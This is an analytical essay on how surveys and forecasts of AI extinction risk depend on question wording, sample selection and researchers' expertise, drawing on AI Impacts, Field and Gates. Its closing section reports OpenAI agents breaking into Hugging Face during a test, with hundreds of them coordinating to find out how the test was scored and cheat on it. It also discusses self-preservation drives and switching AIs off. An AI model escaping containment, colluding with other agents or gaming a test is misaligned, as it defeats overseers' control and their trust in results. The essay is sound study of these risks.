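Since 2022, most groups whose forecasts have been scored have underestimated AI's revenue and its performance on technical tests. Superforecasters and the public have done so more than experts. The clearest overestimates have been about how soon AI would replace human workers. Underestimating progress does not by itself mean that these groups have underestimated the danger.

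The closest thing to a scored forecast of danger seems to support the claim. OpenAI rates how much its models could help someone cause harm. The 421 forecasters of 2025 gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high within the year, which it did. According to Epoch AI, the forecasters had underrated how much a language model could help people without specialist training. But the rating doesn't cover how many people will try to cause harm, or whether safeguards and the police will stop them. A forecaster could therefore underestimate the rating while overestimating the number of attacks.

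The tournament's more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about extinction. Better forecasts of AI capabilities may not narrow the disagreement over this risk. Suppose, for example, that two people each give a 20% chance that AI will surpass humans at nearly everything by 2035. One thinks such AI would carry a 10% risk of extinction and the other thinks 0.1%, so their overall estimates are 2% and 0.02%. If both then see the record of the past four years and raise the 20% to 60%, their overall estimates triple to 6% and 0.06%, but the first is still 100 times the second.

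## How much do risk estimates depend on the wording of the question?

AI researchers' best-known estimates of AI risk come from surveys that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The newest answers date from December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, the team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

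In the main risk question, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, and the mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some people gave very large figures. Across all versions of the question, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

Researchers' fear may have grown much less than the median, which doubled from 5% in October 2023 to 10% fourteen months later. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% or 10% and seldom say 7%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the respondents answer 10% or more. About 47% did so in 2023, averaged over the versions of the question, and 51% did in 2024. The median would double if four or five people in every hundred changed their minds.

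### Four questions about one catastrophe

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues used four questions about catastrophe. Every respondent divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, of machines outperforming humans at every task. Each then answered one of three randomly assigned questions about human extinction or similar disempowerment.

| Subject of the question | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
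|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome (e.g. extinction), assuming such machines exist | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |

The last row should not be higher than the second. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by any route. This looks like the mistake the analysts made about Poland, but the evidence for it is weaker here. The shares differ by four percentage points, and with groups of 1,321 and 661 people, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The medians differed in the same way in 2022, though with much smaller groups.

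The first row is also odd because assuming that the machines will exist should raise the estimate, if it has any effect, yet this version produced the fewest high answers. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have left less for the worst one. It is also possible that some people think severe disempowerment is good, as a reader pointed out about other questions in the comments on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*. They could expect humans to lose power without calling it an extremely bad outcome.

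Survey answers are harder to compare when they express probabilities in words instead of numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers in which 36% agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether AI that can improve itself could be a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible and 33% somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Neither result can be converted into a probability, because one person may call a 2% chance plausible while another may use the word only for chances of at least 40%.

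Open questions also produce different answers. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, Portfolio reports. This doesn't contradict a median of 10%. Someone can think that AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending human control and still first mention fake videos they saw recently when asked what worries them. In AI Impacts' own 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 43% to 46% said the same of scenarios in which powerful AI has the wrong goals.

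### Tasks, occupations and dates

Wording has a larger effect on dates, which matter for risk because they determine how long people have to prepare. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. For every occupation, the date was 2098. It should be the same or earlier, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The gap between the two dates was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

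No single researcher need have contradicted herself, because different people answered the two questions, but two random groups should have held much the same views. The raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, sets out, make it possible to test one innocent explanation, that only the task group had to assume science would continue undisrupted. These are the medians:

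| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Let $q$ be the chance that science avoids major disruption for the next 20 years. If it does, the researchers gave machines a 30% chance of mastering every task, and therefore every occupation. The overall chance for occupations must then be at least $0.3q$. But the answer for occupations was 2%, so:

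$$0.3\,q \le 0.02 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \le 0.07$$

For this explanation to hold, researchers would have to think that science has at least a 93% chance of suffering a major disruption within 20 years. Medians from two groups don't combine exactly like one person's beliefs, but that probably doesn't make the explanation plausible.

The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This brought a hard case to mind, while the task group was not asked to name the hardest task. If this caused the difference, the occupation group may have thought more carefully, or it may have focused too much on one job that is hard to automate. AI Impacts could test whether the order matters by asking half of the task group to name the hardest task before giving a date.

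Grace and colleagues also estimated the timing indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they joined it, and then assuming that progress would continue at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, which is closer to the 24 years researchers gave when asked directly about all tasks than to the 93 they gave for all occupations. This isn't strong support for the earlier date, because each researcher judged only one area, and when machines could do everything would depend on the hardest area.

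The public mostly hears the task result, which gives the earlier date. Adamczewski found that it had received far more coverage than the occupation result, although Grace and colleagues gave the two equal prominence. He prefers to merge them, which for the 2023 data gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Merging prevents anyone from picking the more convenient date, but the average of two incompatible answers isn't necessarily closer to the truth than either.

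The raw answers also show that researchers give later dates when the survey fixes the years instead of the probabilities. The date by which they gave AI a 50% chance of doing every task was 20 years away with fixed probabilities and 40 years away with fixed years. For the job of shop assistant, a typical answer from the fixed-years group would have been among the most sceptical 15% or so of answers in the fixed-probabilities group. Every round of the survey has found later dates with fixed years.

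Nobody has established why the two formats produce different answers, but both contain numbers that can influence an unsure person. Someone asked for the year by which a milestone is 90% likely must largely assume that the milestone is coming. Someone asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years can express doubt by giving a small number each time. A researcher with no settled view could easily seem to expect the milestone soon in the first format and to doubt it in the second. A government can't learn whether it has 20 or 40 years to prepare from a survey in which the format alone makes that difference.

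### Percentages and odds

The largest recorded effect of wording is on estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute varied how it asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. In one version, people first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than with the usual wording, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A drop of six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, would turn an estimate of 5% into 1 in 20 million.

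This version changed both the examples and the format, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. Both probably lower people's estimates, since the lightning figure gives them a very small number to anchor on and "1 in X" encourages them to write a large X. Percentages aren't neutral either. On a scale from 0 to 100, 1% looks like the smallest answer apart from zero, though it is 3,000 times the chance of being killed by lightning in the example. People who think extinction is very unlikely but not impossible may therefore write 1% or 5%.

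AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers respond in the same way. If they did, their 10% could stand for almost any probability. But someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also answered 10%, 25% or 50%, and it would be strange if all of them meant a tiny number. And people who had thought a lot about the social impact of very advanced AI gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents, although they had presumably had more occasion to compare the risk with rare events.

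The first two replies counter the idea that researchers have a tiny number in mind and write it down badly. They are weaker if many researchers have no number in mind and make one up to fit the scale they are given. Such a researcher could write 10% on one form and 1 in 100,000 on another, and mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about" both times. The third reply has a different weakness, because people who already consider AI dangerous are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

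Grace and colleagues think researchers' training with numbers may protect them from this wording effect, which is plausible. AI Impacts knew of only one experiment that had found an effect this large. Giving a random half of AI researchers the odds version, with and without the examples, would settle the matter at little cost. Until someone does that, the 10% figure is best read as a sign of serious concern, expressed on a percentage scale, not as a quantity to calculate with.

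### A share of votes reported as a probability

People can also change the meaning of a survey's numbers when they report them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict what share of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. It asked this because a forecast about which description will fit best can't be scored unless someone judges the fit. The average predictions were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, but the institute first reported these as the chances of each scenario.

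A predicted share of votes and a probability can be very different. Take three experts who all predict that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid":

- The first is certain that the panel will split, with 23% choosing "rapid" and most of the others choosing "moderate". She gives "rapid" no chance of winning the vote.
- The second thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. She gives it a 23% chance of winning.
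- The third thinks there is a 60% chance that "rapid" will narrowly win a three-way split with 35% of the votes, and a 40% chance that it will get only 5%. Her predicted share is 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 5% = 23%, but she gives it a 60% chance of winning.

A blogger called titotal did much to expose the mistake, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The institute has since corrected the report and its online summary. The true probability could be higher or lower than 23%, so the mistake wasn't biased towards alarm or complacency. But it was wrong to quote the original figure as the experts' chance of rapid progress, because no expert had given that number.

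### Who answers, and who pays

Even a well-worded question can give a misleading result if the people who answer it are unrepresentative. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) explained that this could happen because only 15% of the researchers replied, and those who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey.

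AI Impacts tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague. It described the subject as "the future of AI progress", did not mention risk, and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but it did not mention extinction until the third page, and many of them had probably left by then.

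The team also looked up 589 researchers who had not replied and compared them with 369 who had. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who had not, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to reply. Those who did gave higher risk estimates than other respondents, so their underrepresentation should have lowered the overall risk estimate.

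The most persuasive check for selection bias is the median estimate among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. AI Impacts found that it was still 5%. About 10% of all respondents said they had thought a great deal about the subject. People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to have joined a survey to warn about it. Bias in the other direction is still possible, because some researchers may refuse to take part in a survey that they think will spread alarm. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had turned down the survey why they did so. Twelve answered, and two of them cited, among other reasons, the harm they thought such research might do.

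How much could this matter? In 2024, 51% of respondents gave a risk of 10% or more. Suppose that researchers with such views were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Halving their number corrects for this, and gives their share of all researchers:

$$\frac{51/2}{51/2 + 49} \approx 34\%$$

A third of the field would still be seriously worried. The share would fall to 10% only if worried researchers were more than nine times as likely as others to reply, which is hard to believe after the checks. The median of 10% is much more sensitive to who replies. If worried researchers were only 5% more likely to reply than others, their true share would be just under half and the median would fall below 10%. The checks also apply to the 2023 survey, which had a higher response rate than the 2024 survey.

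In 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with current and former employees of leading AI companies. It had filmed 22 people and released 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. The sample is strongly selected, because Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts. Palisade also acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented and that most of those who agreed to an interview had something to say. The interviews are evidence that some insiders are very worried, but they can't show how many.

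The 2023 survey's funding also raises suspicion, because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for it, both support work on catastrophic risks from AI. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please any funder because such funding is easy to find, and that much of the money went to respondents to make the sample less biased. A biased organisation would also make the first argument. It is more reassuring that Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and published their questions and anonymised data, which let Adamczewski redo their calculations. Funders could still influence which questions a survey asks, and asking several questions about extinction will lead to more headlines about it.

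### Whether the numbers can guide policy

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy, whoever supplies them. A probability can be based on how often something has happened before, as an insurer's is, or on a well-tested theory, as an astronomer's estimate of an asteroid strike is. Extinction from AI has no past record and no accepted theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and a good record of predicting elections is little evidence that they can predict rare catastrophes. On this view, a government that restricts AI because experts put the risk of extinction at 10% is treating a guess as a measurement.

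AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are probably not very reliable, but gives two reasons to collect them. First, even if the estimates are inaccurate, a survey can show that many AI researchers worry about extinction, which people used to say none of them did. Second, policy always involves guesses about the future. An official who decides against restricting AI because the risk is unproven is guessing that the risk is small, and that guess is harder to examine without a numerical estimate.

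Suppose a safety measure would remove one-hundredth of the risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive, the measure would save four million lives on average if the risk is 5%, but only four if the risk is one in 20 million. The college graduates' answers moved by about that much when the wording changed. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that these estimates can't justify an expensive measure by themselves. But refusing to give a number doesn't help the official, who must still decide whether the measure is worth its cost.

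She can instead ask how high the risk would have to be for the measure to be worthwhile. If that threshold is one in a million, she doesn't need to know whether the experts' 10% should be 3%, although she would need to take the odds experiment seriously. If it is 8%, the whole case depends on a figure that rewording could easily change, and she should look for other grounds. Many safety measures have other benefits that could provide them. Better security at AI laboratories, for instance, also protects against ordinary theft.

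### Answers that stay the same

In every survey round and every version of the question, the median researcher has put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 5% or more. In 2023, 48% of the researchers who thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. But these questions all asked for percentages, so the results don't show whether researchers would give similar estimates if asked for odds.

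Support for safety research can be measured without a probability scale. The share of researchers who wanted society to give it a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Grace and colleagues tested the wording of this question too. They gave half of the 2023 respondents an extra example of safety research, about biased AI systems, and it made no difference to the answers.

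The trend toward earlier dates also holds across different wordings. Between 2022 and 2024, the forecast dates for all tasks and for all occupations both moved earlier. In 2023 the fixed-years group, which gives the later dates, expected a shorter wait than the two groups combined had expected a year before. From 2022 to 2023, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

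Wanting more safety research also doesn't mean wanting slower progress. AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

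## What do AI researchers overlook because of their expertise?

Journalists and officials ask AI researchers about risk because they know how the systems work, but that knowledge may not help much in judging risk. Yampolskiy points out that someone who knows everything about cement doesn't necessarily know where a building needs emergency exits. Expertise might even make people worse at judging risk, if it gives them habits that work well in a laboratory but badly for predicting a new technology.

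People who suspect that expertise makes AI researchers overlook things often cite Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day. On 11 September 1933, he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of getting useful power from atoms were "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in a London newspaper. As he later remembered it, he was crossing a street when he saw how it might be done. If an atom absorbed one neutron, split and released two more, those two could split two further atoms, and so on in a chain reaction. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, the day after the speech, and the first working chain reaction to 2 December 1942.

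*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes Rutherford as saying that nobody could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". He was right about that. His colleagues had built a machine that fired protons at lithium, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it released. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) calls the remark perfectly reasonable for this reason. Two days later, a short report in a New Zealand newspaper, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), left out the qualification and said that experiments had simply proved the hopes to be moonshine. But Rutherford also seems to have made a broader forecast, which was wrong. According to a 1939 biography, he told the meeting that commercially useful atomic energy was unlikely ever to be possible.

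Rutherford's expertise is hard to blame for the mistake, because other experts didn't make it. Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had studied radioactivity with Rutherford, had been convinced for years that people would one day harness the atom. Francis Aston, who worked in the same laboratory as Rutherford, had told the British Association in 1922 that this might be humanity's greatest achievement. Szilard was largely guessing. He knew of no element that would behave as he needed, his favourite candidate (beryllium) doesn't, and his 1934 patent relied partly on particles that nobody had observed. Scientists discovered the fission of uranium only at the end of 1938, so it was reasonable for physicists to ignore Szilard before then.

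We also remember the story because Rutherford turned out to be wrong. In the same 1922 speech, Aston mentioned that a nuclear reaction might get out of control and detonate all the water on Earth, but dismissed the possibility as too remote to consider seriously. He was right, so people rarely tell that story. To learn whether specialists tend to underestimate the consequences of their work, we would have to count the possibilities they dismissed that never happened as well as those that did.

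### What AI researchers know about AI safety

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) studied AI researchers in particular. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the average rating in each group and the share of all respondents who agreed.

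| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff | All who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 42% |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 57% |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 37% |
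| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 17% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |

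Respondents who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals were also more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always switch them off. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". People who held it also tended to want AGI sooner. Others expected AIs to develop drives of their own and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe, a view Field calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

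Field then asked how well people knew some terms from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and among academics the figure was 70%. For scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, it was 58%. Even the alignment problem, the basic difficulty of getting AI to pursue human values reliably, was no more than a name to a third of them. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

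People who knew these terms were less likely to say the risks were overstated. Field infers that some scepticism may come more from not having read the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, a reading list would be an easy way to correct the error.

### Does unfamiliarity cause the scepticism?

51% of respondents agreed with the statement "Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs", which is close to instrumental convergence in plain words, although most respondents barely knew that term. Safety researchers scored only about a third of a point higher on this statement than academics and industry staff. The groups differed far more over whether an off switch would still work. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with technical terms in their own field. About 40% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning.

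The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in people's answers. Even this may be weak evidence about ordinary AI researchers. Each average in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh, so the column almost certainly describes seven people. Most of Field's safety researchers also came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which funded the survey.

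Seven people can produce much of a weak correlation. If a fraction $p$ of a sample differs from everyone else by $\Delta x$ on one answer and $\Delta y$ on another, this difference alone contributes

$$r = \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta x\,\Delta y}{s_x s_y}$$

where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations, which measure how spread out the answers are. The safety researchers were about 8% of the sample and scored 1.7 points lower than the others on whether the risks are overstated. Suppose that on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, they averaged 3.5 and everyone else averaged 1.2, which would fit the percentages above. Then:

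$$r \approx \frac{0.08 \times 0.92 \times 2.3 \times (-1.7)}{1.3 \times 1.2} \approx -0.18$$

On these assumptions, most of the correlation comes from the gap between seven safety researchers and everyone else. Among the others, knowing the term would barely correlate with greater concern. One of Field's results depends less on these seven. Of the people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. None of the seven can have agreed, given their average of 1.29, but leaving them out would raise the 15% to only a little over 20%.

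A real link could also run in the opposite direction, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard began, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI was around 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The audience may have come because they were already worried. Surveying specialists in AI risk instead of AI researchers introduces the same kind of selection. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 such specialists judged 18 of 24 risks at least 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions. Their definition of catastrophe was also broad enough to include $100 billion of damage.

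To find out which way the influence runs, one can give people something to read and see whether they change their minds. Field did this as well, assigning each respondent at random to one of four short texts:

- "Myths and Moonshine", in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who borrows Rutherford's word for the title, explains the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals;
- an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies;
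- a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
- a *Wired* article about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, for comparison.

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They found Russell the most convincing, and on average they became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment was too small to support Field's interpretation that the two views are robust and that people resist changing them. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. If individual ratings vary by about 0.8 of a point from one answer to the next, the experiment could detect a difference between two texts only if their effects differed by about half a point, which a reading of less than five minutes would rarely achieve.

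Conversation may have more effect. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to leading conferences, and presented the main arguments about AI risk to them. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers were describing their own changes to someone who had been friendly to them, and there was no comparison group.

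The interviews also test Field's hypothesis better, because Gates explained each argument before asking for an opinion. One argument was that highly intelligent systems will dangerously fail to do exactly what their designers intended. At some point in the interview, 55 of the researchers called this argument valid, and 30 of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment. Researchers who had heard of alignment were only slightly more likely to agree. Many researchers evidently hadn't encountered the arguments before, and after hearing them, they were still split roughly in half.

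Those who rejected the argument most often told Gates that:

- developers would solve such problems in the normal course of building AI;
- humans have alignment problems too, and the world copes;
- testing would catch faults before release;
- nobody would design the system's objective so badly;
- alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

Gates also asked whether an AI would have reason to prevent people from switching it off. Respondents usually replied that designers would not give it such an incentive, or that human overseers would step in. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and no one else checked them thoroughly, so the counts are approximate. But the objections are about how engineering works, and a definition of instrumental convergence would not answer them.

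### Habits that could mislead an expert

If these researchers are wrong despite knowing the literature, one possible reason is that they judge future systems by the faults of present ones. An engineer who spends her days with things that don't work may find it hard to imagine them working. In Gates's interviews, 22% said that humanity would never build AGI, most commonly because they couldn't see it coming from current progress. None of the researchers who worked on language expected it within 50 years. OpenAI released ChatGPT about nine months later, and in an October 2026 Cybernews poll described by Playtech, 22% thought that AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Gates interviewed only a few language specialists and defined AGI loosely, so this isn't a scored forecast. Together with the researchers' late dates for mathematics, though, it is fairly good evidence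 that the habit exists. The evidence that expertise causes it is poor, since superforecasters and the public, who know less about AI, gave even later dates.

Researchers also distrust arguments that come without experiments. Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field cites, distinguishes an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, from a philosophical one, which reasons about very advanced systems that nobody can yet examine. Most AI researchers are trained in the engineering approach. After the reading, one of Field's respondents complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Some of the people Gates interviewed said they would take up alignment research only if they saw examples of the problem in current systems. This is the best documented of the habits because researchers describe it themselves. It becomes a mistake when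 people apply it selectively. Another of Field's respondents wrote that anyone with a scientific brain knows not to extrapolate from a graph, yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, extending the trend produced forecasts at least as accurate as the average participant's.

The illusion of control is on Andrew Critch's list of well-supported biases, but nobody seems to have measured it in AI researchers. It would be natural in people who write the code and can stop the program, and several of the objections that Gates heard depend on testing and oversight going well. Field's table, however, shows little sign of it. Industry staff, who presumably have the most direct control over AI systems, were slightly less confident about the off switch than academics.

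Events have since shown that such confidence can be misplaced. In July 2026, according to *Bloomberg*, via Insider.gr, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test without the researchers running it knowing. One failure doesn't establish that the researchers had been overconfident. But if teams wrote down before each test how likely they thought the AI was to stay contained, anyone could compare their estimates with the results after a few hundred tests.

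Encountering AI every day might also make researchers more comfortable with it, through the mere-exposure effect, which is on Critch's list too. But people can like something familiar without thinking it safe, and the evidence from AI, if anything, points the other way. Safety researchers work with the same systems and are the most worried, and the AI Impacts respondents who had thought a lot about very advanced AI were no calmer than the rest. Neither comparison is decisive, because worry may have led people to work on safety or think about advanced AI in the first place. Following new employees through their first years at an AI company would be a fairer test.

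Finally, it is unpleasant to believe that one's life's work might be dangerous. Yampolskiy quotes Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, on a further threat to people's self-esteem: a machine that outperforms humans might make them feel useless, so they have a reason to reject the evidence for it. That could apply with special force to people who are proud of their intelligence. It is also the least tested of these ideas. The 77% of Field's respondents who thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe weren't behaving like people who couldn't bear the thought. And a safety researcher's identity depends on the danger being real, so the same mechanism could produce too much alarm. (Pay and career prospects are a separate source of pressure.)

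### What specialists see that others miss

Specialists are often slow to worry because they know how things fail in practice. Rutherford knew how much energy his colleagues' machine consumed, while newspapers were promising an end to manual labour. Hinton, an AI expert, was wrong about the future of radiologists, a prediction that people who knew radiologists' daily work were better placed to doubt. The most concerned of Field's respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts than the others, so they may have blind spots too.

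Detailed knowledge doesn't always reassure people, either. In Gates's interviews, more than 60% of the researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding it for good results, accepted the argument that AI will fail to do what its designers intended, compared with fewer than half of those in computer vision and language. The subgroups were small, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. People in reinforcement learning regularly see a system find an unintended way to earn its reward, which is the kind of failure the argument describes.

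Many specialists also worry about risks other than runaway AI. Seventeen of the researchers Gates interviewed were more concerned about people misusing AI than about AI pursuing goals of its own. One of Field's respondents thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another feared slow damage to society from fake news and inequality. According to Playtech, most of the researchers in the Cybernews poll also thought the main risks came from how people use the technology. A survey with questions only about runaway AI could make these specialists look complacent.

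Waiting for data is sound when mistakes show up early and people can fix them. Engineers have made many technologies safe by letting them fail on a small scale and fixing what broke. With AI, however, the first unmistakable evidence of a loss of control might be the disaster itself. People can act on that possibility without treating speculation as fact. Leo Szilard knew that his idea of a nuclear chain reaction might be wrong, but he still assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret and looked for £2,000 to pay someone to test the elements one by one. The physicists he approached were entitled to doubt the idea, but they had no enthusiasm for it even though testing it would have cost little.

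### How researchers' opinion had moved by 2026

In 2009 the main American association of AI researchers convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel, quoted by Yampolskiy, reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs design ever better AIs, and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". By December 2024 the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10%. A panel and a survey are not directly comparable, but it is hard to imagine a similar panel dismissing the subject today.

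The Cybernews poll suggests that many researchers now want to act on the concern. Nearly 40% said that companies should slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half would slow or stop it. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34% preferred a slower pace, but the question and the sample were different, so the increase may not be real. Most of the researchers had not become pessimists, however. Playtech reports that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 29% expected it to be bad.

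Individual researchers have made more dramatic statements. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were racing to build systems they could not fully control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not agree to slow down (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he called absurdly high, according to SMARTmania. These figures cover different periods and conditions, so they can't be averaged. They also come largely from people who work on safety, many of whom had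 long been worried.

The statement by Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, is more informative because it reports a change in his view. He said he *now* saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

For most of the previous two years, people who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument, Insider.gr reports. The break-in at Hugging Face did much to reverse this. SMARTmania reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Other companies then disclosed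 similar incidents. The researchers Gates interviewed had asked for examples in real systems and had expected testing to catch such behaviour before it did any harm outside, but in this case the harm arose from a test.

In earlier surveys, researchers predicted human-level AI more than a decade sooner after ChatGPT appeared than they had before, but the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell. The break-in might change minds when better chatbots had not, because it was evidence about what AI would do when nobody was watching, rather than about what it could do.

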